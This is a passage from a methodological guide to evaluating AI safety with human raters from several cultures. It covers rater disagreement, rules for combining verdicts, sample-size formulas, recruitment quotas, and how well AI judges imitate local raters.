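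With separate scores, the evaluator can also compare how well a model does in one culture and in another, relative to the other models. In the invented example, the reliability of that comparison is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0063) = 0.76. The error is small because judges in every culture rated the same responses on the same day, so most of the error from prompts and the day cancels out.

Evaluators can't keep raising the coefficient by fixing more facets. Brennan points out that fixing every facet would make the error zero by definition, and no measurement is that precise.

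### Disagreement inside a culture

Even within one culture, disagreement among members may or may not be error. Jorgensen and Jak (2026), in *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, discuss teachers who rate their own school, for instance on how much parents expect of their children. If the aim is to measure something about the school, differences between its teachers' ratings are error. Jorgensen and Jak distinguish this from a group score that summarizes the traits of individual members.

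AI evaluations can use both kinds of question. A rater asked whether people in India would find an answer offensive is reporting on India, much as the teachers report on their school, while a rater asked "do you find this unsafe?" is giving a personal opinion. The average of such opinions may be reliable and still reveal little about what individual raters think. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 could mean that every rater gave a 3, or that half gave a 1 and the other half a 5.

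### The case for keeping disagreement

Many researchers who use labelled data think that averages and majority votes discard too much information. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had crowd workers identify the medical relation that a sentence expressed. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said that when antibiotics were scarce, people had used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence only suggests that antibiotics treat the disease. The disagreement showed that it was ambiguous, and Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is "not noise but signal". The spread of answers settled with about 15 workers per sentence.

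Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. A majority vote makes sense for deciding whether a picture shows a bird, but when raters judge whether a comment is toxic, it keeps only one answer where several may be reasonable. Plank therefore urges researchers to publish every rater's label.

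When raters judge values, a majority vote can also erase a minority's view. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) criticizes majority voting for making the majority's opinion look like objective advice. In the earlier example, where ten people in a pool of 100 respond like the Black raters, the published label "safe" would hide that most of the ten objected.

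Basile and colleagues describe two remedies. The weaker one is to collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, while the stronger one is to keep all the labels when training and testing a model. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and likewise criticize the search for a single correct label as a "consensus trap".

Keeping the full distribution of answers can also save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used the DICES ratings to simulate two models that predict how people label conversations. One reproduced the human answers as well as possible, and the other had 30% of its answers scrambled. Detecting the worse model took 1,000 ratings when the researchers compared each model's spread of answers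 with the human one, and 5,000 when they compared only the most common answer for each conversation. The difference was smaller for toxicity ratings of social media comments, where the two methods needed 1,000 and 2,500 ratings.

### The case against keeping all of it

Some disagreement is error, and Kraus and Kroll want researchers to fix it while keeping the disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs. Error may account for only a modest share of the disagreement in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

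Even Aroyo and Welty remove some workers, but only those who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. They also set aside the least clear sentences before judging the workers. This is safer than removing everyone who often disagrees with the majority. This method would probably keep the ten raters in the example, since they would agree with one another on 58% of such conversations, compared with 54% among the other 90.

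Two newer methods try to separate error from real differences more directly. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label, then judge in a second round whether the labels and explanations were valid. An unusual label can be kept if the reason for it is judged valid. When the labels concern values, though, someone who cares nothing for monarchy may reject "it insults the king" as a reason, so the second round would need judges from more than one culture.

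*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic differences between groups. On artificial data, the model recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods. But the result depends on which groups the researcher defines. Labels from a sincere rater whose views are unusual within their group could still look like noise. Demographic traits also explain little of how safety raters differ.

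Another objection is practical, because a developer's filter must either block a response or let it through, however many opinions the dataset preserves. Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. A developer could similarly store who objected to a response and why. This would make the decision easier to review later, but the developer would still have to choose whether to block the response.

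### Which disagreements come back

Recruiting new raters from the same pool tests whether the panel's verdict holds for the pool, whereas asking the same raters again tests whether their views are settled. If 60% of the pool would call a response unsafe, 40% or 80% of a ten-person panel could easily do so by chance.

The reliability of majority verdicts is harder to estimate than that of averages. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, note that the standard formula for predicting the reliability of an average has no known equivalent for majority votes. To estimate the reliability of majority verdicts, a publisher has to repeat the task or simulate repeats by resampling the ratings.

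Differences between groups need the same check. The 34-point gap between Black and White raters over the lynching conversation is based on 23 and 25 people, so its 95% margin of error is about 27 points either way. The researchers probably chose that conversation because the gap was striking, so a second panel would probably find a smaller one.

If a gap between cultures' ratings disappears with new raters, it is noise, whichever of the three verdicts the evaluator wants. If the gap remains, and neither poor translation nor different recruitment explains it, it counts as error when the evaluator wants one verdict for all cultures, but as information when the evaluator wants a separate verdict for each.

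### Combining verdicts on one response

When disagreement about a single response persists, the decision depends on how the evaluator combines the votes. Two contested items reported by Saakyan and colleagues show how much this matters. Eleven of 15 raters in one group of countries objected to the post about Uganda, compared with one of five in another. None of the eight raters in one group objected to the comment about the Catholic Church, while all five in another did.

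| Rule | Uganda post | Church comment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 60% object: unsafe | 38% object: safe |
| Average of the two groups | 73% and 20%, average 47%: safe | 0% and 100%, average 50%: tie |
| Unsafe if either group's majority objects | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A majority vote across all raters gives more weight to whichever group supplied the most people. If the first group had had five raters for the Uganda post and the second had had 15, and the share objecting within each group had stayed the same, only 33% of all raters would have objected and the post would have counted as safe.

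Averaging the groups removes that problem but gives each person in a small group a lot of weight. One more objection among the five raters would have raised the average to 57% and reversed the verdict.

Basile and colleagues also list the option of collecting at least 12 ratings per item and discarding any item without a statistically significant majority. This would discard both of these items. That may be sensible when training a model to recognise birds, but a safety test would lose the cases that people most need to argue about.

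The third rule, "unsafe if any culture says so", ensures that larger groups can't outvote a smaller one. But it flags more responses by chance as the number of cultures grows. Suppose 40% of people in every culture would call a response unsafe, so the true majority verdict is "safe" everywhere. In a panel of ten, there is a 17% chance that six or more will object anyway. With k cultures, the chance that at least one panel does so is

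$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^k$$

This comes to 60% with five cultures and 84% with ten. If the evaluator pooled all the raters instead, the chance of a mistaken "unsafe" would fall as cultures were added, to 6% with five and 2% with ten.

One remedy is to require at least eight objections out of ten, which cuts the chance of a false alarm in at least one of five cultures from 60% to 6%. But if 70% of people in a culture really object, their panel would reach that threshold only 38% of the time.

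A second panel works better. If a culture's objection counts only when ten new raters from that culture confirm it, the chance of a false alarm is 13%, and the objection still counts 72% of the time in the culture where 70% object. Only responses that a first panel has flagged need the extra raters.

Adding cultures also uncovers more real objections, so this rule would block more content even without chance errors. A developer might accept that for instructions on harming children, where missing an objection could cause serious harm, but not for jokes.

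### Whose judgment should count

Judges' ratings can be averaged with each culture weighted equally, which gives Norway as much influence as India, or with each person weighted equally, which gives India about 250 times as much influence as Norway. Either average could be very reliable, so reliability figures cannot show which weighting is right.

Giving each culture its own verdict still lets the majority in each country decide, and that majority may be the group from which a minority most needs protection. The "any culture" rule has the same weakness because it protects only the groups the evaluator defined. If the US counts as one culture, the ten raters in the earlier example have no veto.

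Some people's judgment may deserve more weight, for instance because a post is about them or because they will have to live with the consequences. The arguments for this are moral and political, and better measurement can't replace them. A panel with no gay people could judge posts like the one about Uganda with a reliability coefficient of 0.95, and a second panel recruited the same way would very likely agree with it.

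## How many items, raters and cultures an evaluation needs

A developer needs many people to judge an answer before deciding whether to block it. Deciding which of two models is better may take only a few ratings of each answer, provided there are plenty of prompts and the raters come from enough places.

### A verdict on one response

Averaging the scores of several raters makes a verdict on a response more reliable. If they all come from the same pool, the Spearman-Brown formula of 1910 predicts the gain:

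$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of a single rater and $r_k$ is that of the average of k raters, which Wong and Paritosh call k-rater reliability. If one rater has a reliability of 0.2, 5 raters reach 0.56, 16 reach 0.80, and 36 reach 0.90. The psychiatrists who judged chatbots' answers to people in distress had a single-rater reliability of 0.269, so a panel would need 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80.

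Wong and Paritosh checked the formula on 353 pairs of words that people rated for similarity. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets agreed at 0.574 (Krippendorff's alpha), and averages of 13 agreed at 0.940. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how agreement rose as more ratings were averaged, so a small pilot can be enough to plan a panel. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, since the first measures how well individuals agree and the second measures how dependable the published average is.

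The formula's prediction holds only for the pool that supplied the ratings. In the invented evaluation, applying the formula to ratings from one country gives a predicted reliability of 0.88 for ten raters. For a verdict about all cultures, the reliability of the same ten raters is only 0.71, and adding more raters from that country could not raise it above 0.81. Ten raters reach 0.81 if two come from each of five countries.

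A yes-or-no verdict by majority vote needs a different calculation. If 70% of a pool would call a response unsafe, a panel of 15 will agree with the pool's majority 95% of the time. If only 60% would, the panel needs about 65 people to agree as often. Few evaluations can recruit that many raters for every response, so it makes sense to treat close votes as undecided.

### A verdict on models

This table applies the invented components to several designs. Each design uses 100 prompts unless noted otherwise, and every rater scores every model's answer to every prompt.

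| Raters | Generalizability coefficient (ranking) | Dependability coefficient (pass mark) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in one culture | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 50 in one culture | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited raters and prompts in one culture | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1 in each of five cultures | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 10 in each of five cultures | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 10 in each of five cultures, over two days | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Increasing the number of raters in one culture from 5 to 50 raises the coefficient for ranking only from 0.69 to 0.75, and the chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order from 81% to 83%. Spreading the 50 raters over five cultures raises that chance to 87%.

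For ranking, five people from five cultures do slightly better than an unlimited number from one, because extra raters don't reduce the error from sampling a single culture.

Five raters from one culture are still too few to decide whether a model meets a pass mark, because the 95% margin around its score is about 0.7 points either way on the five-point scale. With ten raters in each of five cultures, the margin falls to about 0.4. More than half of the remaining error in the ranking comes from collecting all the ratings on one day, so the next improvement is to spread them over two days, which costs little.

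### If cultures rank models alike

These results depend on mc, the variance component for differences in how cultures rank models. If mc were zero, 50 raters would give a generalizability coefficient of 0.88 whether they came from one culture or five. A developer who only wanted a ranking could then recruit wherever it was cheapest. A developer who set a pass mark would still benefit from recruiting in several cultures, because some cultures might score every model lower. The dependability coefficient would be 0.74 with five cultures and 0.66 with one.

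Nobody has a good estimate of mc for current chatbots, whose answers probably express values too similar to reveal it. If mc were 0.04, twice the value in the example, the coefficient for ranking would be 0.65 with 50 raters from one culture and 0.82 with ten from each of five cultures. Recruiting in several cultures therefore raises the coefficient a lot if cultures disagree, and hardly at all if they agree.

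### More people or more ratings

In the table above, 50 raters who each score a model's answers to all 100 prompts produce 5,000 ratings per model. Most of those ratings are unnecessary. The next table compares ways to use only 500 ratings per model in one culture. Each rater still scores every model's answer to the prompts they see.

| Prompts | Raters | Prompts per rater | Ratings per response | Generalizability coefficient |
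|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.75 |

The number of different people matters much more here than the number of ratings per response. Fifty people who each rate a tenth of the items rank the models about as reliably as 50 people who rate everything. The same is true across cultures. If ten raters in each of five cultures judge ten prompts each, with no prompt repeated, the resulting 500 ratings per model give a coefficient of 0.85.

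With such a sparse design, an evaluator can't tell who objects to which response, or whether one culture scored lower because of its values or because it happened to get harder prompts. Having everyone also rate a small shared set of prompts can solve much of this.

### What another culture costs

Recruiting in a new country usually involves translation, local checks and a new supplier. Suppose this costs $C_c$ per culture and each rater costs $C_r$. If every rater scores all the prompts, the best number of raters per culture for a ranking is

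$$n_r = \sqrt{\frac{C_c}{C_r} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{m(r:c)} + \sigma^2_{res}/n_i}{\sigma^2_{mc} + \sigma^2_{mic}/n_i}}$$

The second fraction compares how much individual raters disagree about the models with how much cultures disagree. If a culture costs $1,000 and a rater $100, the best number in the invented example is about five raters per culture. A budget of $10,000 then pays for six or seven cultures and gives 0.85. Five cultures with ten raters each cost the same and also give 0.85, so the exact number of raters per culture hardly matters. Spending the whole budget on one culture with 90 raters gives 0.75.

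If each culture costs $4,000, as much as 40 raters, a second culture is still worth adding: the same budget covers ten raters in each of two cultures, for a coefficient of 0.80, or 60 raters in one, for 0.75. Using a pass mark requires more raters per culture (about nine instead of five at the lower price), because differences in severity then count as error.

### Simulations of the number of raters

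Several studies have used simulations to work out how many human ratings are needed, mostly to tell which of two AI models better predicts people's ratings. This differs from having people rate the models' answers, because the models in these studies label text themselves.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) fitted a simulation to ratings of toxic and offensive social media posts. The simulation included two models, one that reproduced the human ratings as well as possible and one that was slightly distorted. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's score for an item and the human average. That makes at least 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets have.

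The best split between items and raters depended on the measure. For mean absolute error, adding raters per item helped more than adding items. Adding items helped more when the researchers counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Extra raters add little to that count because a slightly more precise average rarely changes which model is closer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters when people choose between categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that adding items helps more when a model only has to match the majority vote, while adding raters helps more when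 it has to match the full range of opinion. They consider the usual one to five raters per item often too few.

Both simulations treat each rating as if it came from a different person. In the multi-level study of DICES and other datasets, Pandita and colleagues kept track of who gave which rating, which raised the number of ratings needed. For toxicity comments that groups of raters had labelled in batches of 20, a comparison based on majority votes needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For the DICES conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the measure was mean absolute error.

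Generalizability theory predicts this, because adding prompts does not average out a rater's severity. In the invented evaluation, an analyst who treated 500 ratings from five people as independent would estimate the error from severity at 0.0005, when it is 0.05.

The size of the difference between models matters at least as much. When the multi-level study scrambled 20% of the worse model's answers instead of 30%, the number of DICES ratings needed with mean absolute error rose from 1,000 to 2,500. With majority votes, 50,000 ratings were no longer enough.

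An evaluator shouldn't copy the recommended splits directly. One of them uses 100 raters per item, so 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. That works in the simulation because the worse model makes its mistakes at random across items. Real models do well on some subjects and badly on others, and ten conversations would miss most of that variation. The results also depend on the original data. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the pattern looked much more like the one for the toxicity comments, which had five raters each.

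### One rating or two

A study of machine translation reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked how often a repeated evaluation would confirm the ranking of translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German (15 systems) and Chinese (13 systems). Three translators judged every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations by sampling from these ratings.

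A ranking counted as stable if every significant difference in one simulated evaluation pointed the same way in another. For a fixed number of ratings, judging each translation once consistently gave more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice.

Stability also depended on how translations were assigned to translators for judging. For German, it roughly doubled when the same translator judged every system's version of a document, compared with free assignment. This fits the invented evaluation, where raters' severity cancels out if the same raters judge every model. When translations were assigned freely, it helped to subtract each translator's average from their scores and divide by the spread of those scores.

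Riley and colleagues also recommend giving translators equal shares of the work, but their evidence was mixed. Equal shares made the German rankings more stable and the Chinese ones less stable. They suspect the Chinese results reflect excessive noise, since those translators often disagreed about individual documents but agreed well about the systems overall.

The studies differ mainly because they measure different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, so errors on individual translations could cancel out. Homan and colleagues used mean absolute error, which requires a good human average for every item, so raters' errors on each item affect the result.

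The raters also differ, because translators who mark errors follow a shared guide, while people judging offence have no common standard. Riley and colleagues cite earlier researchers who concluded that each translation needed at least 15 ratings when the raters were crowd workers not trained to use such a guide. Riley and colleagues warn that their own advice may not apply to non-experts, and it doesn't cover pass marks.

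### Preference tests

Many evaluations simply ask which of two answers people prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for these. If δ is the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%, the number of judgments needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluation needs about 731 judgments if one model wins 56% of the time, and about 2,900 if it wins 53%. Finding no difference between such models with 300 judgments therefore does not show that they are equally good.

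The rule ignores ties and assumes independent judgments, so it gives a minimum. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had people in the US and UK talk with two chatbots and then compare them. The participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. At those rates, 731 decisive judgments would take about 810 comparisons for the overall winner and about 2,090 for safety. The participants chose their own topics, many of which probably gave them little reason to think about safety.

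Lee found that concentrating on the most revealing prompts saves money only when the difference between models shows up mainly in a few types of prompt, which was uncommon in the data.

### Whom to recruit

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. None of the eight safety datasets they reviewed used all four criteria, though D3CODE balanced age and gender within its cultural zones. Without such balance, one country's panel might be mostly young men and another's mostly older women, and the effects of age and gender could be mistaken for cultural differences.

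Setting a quota for every combination of traits soon requires too many raters. Four quadrants, three age bands and two genders make 24 groups, and adding four ethnic categories raises that to 96, which a pool of 50 raters can't fill. The practical alternative is to balance each trait separately within each culture. For example, half of the Indian raters could be women and a third could be over 55, without requiring a fixed number of Indian women over 55.

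Reweighting can correct an unbalanced pool of raters afterwards. If people over 55 make up 40% of the population but only 10 of 100 raters, each older rater can count six times as much as a younger one. But the average then depends heavily on ten people. If opinions vary equally within both age groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an unweighted average from 50 raters.

Weights also can't represent people who are missing from the sample, or correct for traits that nobody recorded. The French government's *compar:IA* site collected more than 250,000 votes from volunteers who compared chatbots, mostly in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). Users don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part but leaves little information for reweighting. Schools and universities use the site heavily. Termignon and colleagues warn that the rankings reflect who chose to take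 part and what they asked. More votes from the same kind of users would not make the rankings more representative.

Whether to hire local experts or ordinary users depends on the question. A few experts in Thai law may be enough to judge whether a joke about the king is illegal in Thailand, because the answer depends on the law rather than public opinion. They are less suited to estimating how many Thais would find the joke offensive. In DICES, safety experts often rated conversations unsafe that most crowd raters considered safe, so an expert panel can't replace a crowd. An evaluator could use experts to check the translation and explain local references, and users to give the ratings.

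### Sending contested responses to more people

Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of items are culturally sensitive, so most responses don't need a large panel. An evaluation could use two stages, with a small panel rating every response and a larger one rating only those that may be contested.

The first panel must include every culture of interest. Suppose 70% of people in one culture and 10% in each of four others would call a response unsafe. A panel of ten, with two people from each culture, has a 75% chance of including at least two who object. If all ten come from one of the four lenient cultures, that chance falls to 26%, and the response will usually go unflagged.

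The threshold for sending a response to a second panel determines how many extra ratings an evaluation needs. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 responses, 100 of them like the one above, and 5% of people in every culture object to each of the other 900. The second panel has 50 people.

| Send to the second panel if | Contested responses caught | Other responses sent | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
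| At least one of ten objects | 96% | 40% | About 33,000 |
| At least two of ten object | 75% | 9% | About 18,000 |
| Always, with no first panel | 100% | 100% | 50,000 |

A developer worried about dangerous instructions would probably choose the first rule, and one checking jokes might accept the second. Under either rule, the second panel should also see a random sample of the responses that passed, which is the only way to find out how many contested ones the first panel missed. A model's average score must weight that sample to represent all the responses that passed, or the contested responses will make the model look worse than it is.

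Saakyan and colleagues suggest that an AI model could also help pick out the responses that need a wider panel.

### When a different pool changed the result

Petrova and colleagues' study shows that the choice of raters can change a ranking even within two countries. It covered 23,404 people and 28 models, and used quotas for age, ethnicity and politics and census-based weights. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

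Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. A company that tested only young people could have chosen a different model from one that tested only older people.

Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect all three traits, so the much larger shift for age is probably real. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

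Other evidence supports this. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups of voters on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, often disagreed about which of two models they preferred. In *Jury Learning* (2022), 16 people chose which kinds of raters should sit on a "jury" that judges whether comments are toxic, and a model predicted how such jurors would vote. These juries reversed some of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on the comments people disagreed about most.

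The pool of raters can also affect the models that developers train. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored an average of 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.

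These effects are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. An AI judge measured toxicity, so the results also depend on how that judge scores it.

How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking the majority vote reduced it by 0.158 and keeping only unanimous items reduced it by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But part of the gap may simply be due to the amount of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers and requiring unanimity left far fewer examples to learn from.

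### Planning an evaluation

The following procedure suits an evaluation that compares several models for users in several countries.

1. **Write down the verdict.** Say whether it concerns single responses, a ranking or a pass mark, and which countries it covers. Then set the precision it needs. For a pass mark, a margin in points on the scale is easier to judge than a coefficient.

2. **Run a crossed pilot.** Eight models, 20 prompts and four raters in each of eight countries would produce 5,120 ratings. Ask the raters to score some of the responses again a few weeks later. A pilot this large costs more than many evaluations, so it makes sense mainly for organisations that will repeat the evaluation. Its ratings can count towards the first evaluation if the questions and instructions stay the same.

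3. **If a full pilot is too expensive, borrow components from a similar study.** For a preference test, Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. That gives only a rough idea. A win rate of 56% in 50 judgments is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%.

4. **Estimate the components and their uncertainty.** The culture components will usually be the least certain. Check whether a few badly translated prompts or careless raters account for them.

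5. **Compare designs, including on pessimistic assumptions.** Repeat the D study with the culture components at zero and at twice their estimates. Prefer a design that does reasonably well in both cases to one that is best only if the estimates are exactly right.

6. **Divide the budget.** Use the actual costs of adding a country, a rater and a rating. For a ranking, first add countries and people, then prompts, and only then repeat ratings of the same response. For verdicts on single responses, spend more on repeat ratings.

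7. **Recruit to quotas within each country.** Record age, gender, ethnicity where that is lawful, and country of birth or longest residence. Recruit a second pool through another supplier in at least one country.

8. **Assign the work.** Let each rater score every model's answer to the prompts they receive, in random order and without the models' names. Give everyone a similar workload and a small shared set of prompts. Spread the work over at least two periods.

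9. **Recalculate the reliability from the final data.** Components from the pilot may not hold for new models or prompts. If the evaluation falls short of the precision set in the first step, collect more of whatever contributes most of the error, or report that the evaluation was too small to separate the models.

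## Whether AI judges can stand in for raters from other cultures

Collecting ratings from people takes a lot of time. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate the cultural appropriateness of six chatbots' answers to 1,623 prompts. Three people rated each answer, and the work took about 2,000 hours. An AI judge could score the same 9,738 answers much faster and more cheaply, and could also score the answers of every new chatbot.

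A developer could use an AI judge to imitate a culture's raters instead of recruiting them. More modestly, the developer could use it to find answers that cultures would probably disagree about, and send only those to human raters.

### Predicting a culture's verdict

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models can imitate raters, using 7,119 items from DICES, CREHate and D3CODE. For each item, a model had to predict whether most raters in each quadrant of the values map would call it unsafe. The researchers trained two models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on some of the human verdicts. They prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant.

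They measured success by F1, which combines the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe items it catches. A model that calls everything unsafe can score well. If 60% of items are unsafe, it gets 0.75.

On DICES and CREHate, the models did better than a rule that calls everything unsafe. They did not consistently beat that rule on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four cultural quadrants (secular or traditional countries, with survival or self-expression values). No model clearly beat it for secular countries with survival values or traditional countries with self-expression values.

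Noise in the human verdicts could explain some of these failures. If 40% of a quadrant's people would object to an item, a panel of three, the minimum size, will have an "unsafe" majority 35% of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore fail this test on many borderline items.

All four models were also small. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, in *Toward Cultural Alignment*. Nineteen people from five African communities scored how well illustrated AI-generated stories about living with diabetes fitted their own culture, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five AI judges scored the same stories with the same rubric.

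| Community | Agreement among people (intraclass correlation) | Correlation of AI judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Luo raters agreed with each other about as well as AmaXhosa raters did, so noisy human scores are unlikely to explain why the AI judges did much worse for the AmaXhosa. But with only about 40 stories per community, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.56.

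The AI judges' scores were also too high or too low on average. Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the AI judges' averages were 35 to 45 points higher. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. The human raters had noticed details that an outsider could easily miss. One story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food, and some of the Portuguese in the Mozambican stories sounded Brazilian.

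Training on local ratings seems to help. Altinisik and colleagues trained a scoring model on their Arabic ratings and tested it on answers from a chatbot it had not seen in training. The model's scores correlated at 0.74 with the average of three human raters. A single rater's scores correlated at 0.66 with the average of the other two, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 with the average of three other raters. The model therefore predicted the three raters' average at least as well as a fourth rater probably would have.

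But the training data included other chatbots' answers to the same prompts, so the test doesn't show how the model would do on new subjects. The model also predicts only an average rating. On the most contested items, Altinisik and colleagues found that raters split between 1 and 5 and gave coherent reasons on both sides, so a predicted 3 would represent neither group.

High agreement can also reflect shared instructions. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's safety labels for answers in South Asian languages agreed with those of 18 bilingual annotators at a kappa of 0.64. The annotators' guidelines closely matched the prompt given to GPT-4o, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4o applied a written policy much as the annotators did.

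An AI judge may not even apply a policy consistently across languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that labeled the Hindi translation of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Developers without local ratings might tell a model to answer as a person from Nigeria or Japan would. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this by prompting five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer survey questions for 15 countries and comparing the results with real survey data. On average, two sets of simulated answers were 6.1 times as far apart as the real answers of two countries. After the researchers optimised the prompt using examples of human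 answers, the simulated sets were still 1.9 times as far apart.

The models' own apparent values were unstable too. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to favour one side, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available.

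These were survey answers from older models, not ratings of chatbots' output. Still, anyone who uses a prompted model as a "Japanese rater" should check that its ratings hold when the options are reordered. If they don't, differences between simulated countries may come from the format.

### Finding contested items

Finding contested items requires less of a model than predicting which culture will object to them. Saakyan and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B and DeBERTa-Large to distinguish D3CODE's 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Labeling every comment sensitive would score 0.67, so both models improved only slightly on that baseline, and only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant.

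Such a model could still save work. Suppose it catches 72% of contested comments and wrongly flags 28% of the others, which would give the same F1. If 100 of 1,000 comments are contested, it would flag 324 comments, 72 of them contested. A random sample of 324 would contain about 32 contested comments.

That estimate is probably optimistic, because the test left out comments that every quadrant considers unsafe. The model also had to learn from human ratings of similar comments, so a developer working in a new area would have to collect those ratings first.

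### Asking one AI judge again

Many evaluators run an AI judge several times and average the scores. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows why this may achieve little. It analyses 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges scored each answer repeatedly, with five wordings of the instructions. The sources of error in the average safety score were:

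| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| AI judges differ in severity | 43.8% |
| Answers within a hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| AI judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| AI judges react differently to the instructions' wording | 12.4% |
| The same judge scores differently when run again | Under 0.5% |

Running the same judge again can reduce only the last of these. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

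The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three judges. Dropping any one of them left the judge-related share between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for the result. All the answers were in English, and MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary.

With a single judge, adding more answers narrows the confidence interval around that judge's average, which may be far from the average of other judges. In Messing's simulation using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, nominal 95% intervals based on 2,000 comparisons contained the panel's average only 78% of the time.

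### Errors that AI judges share

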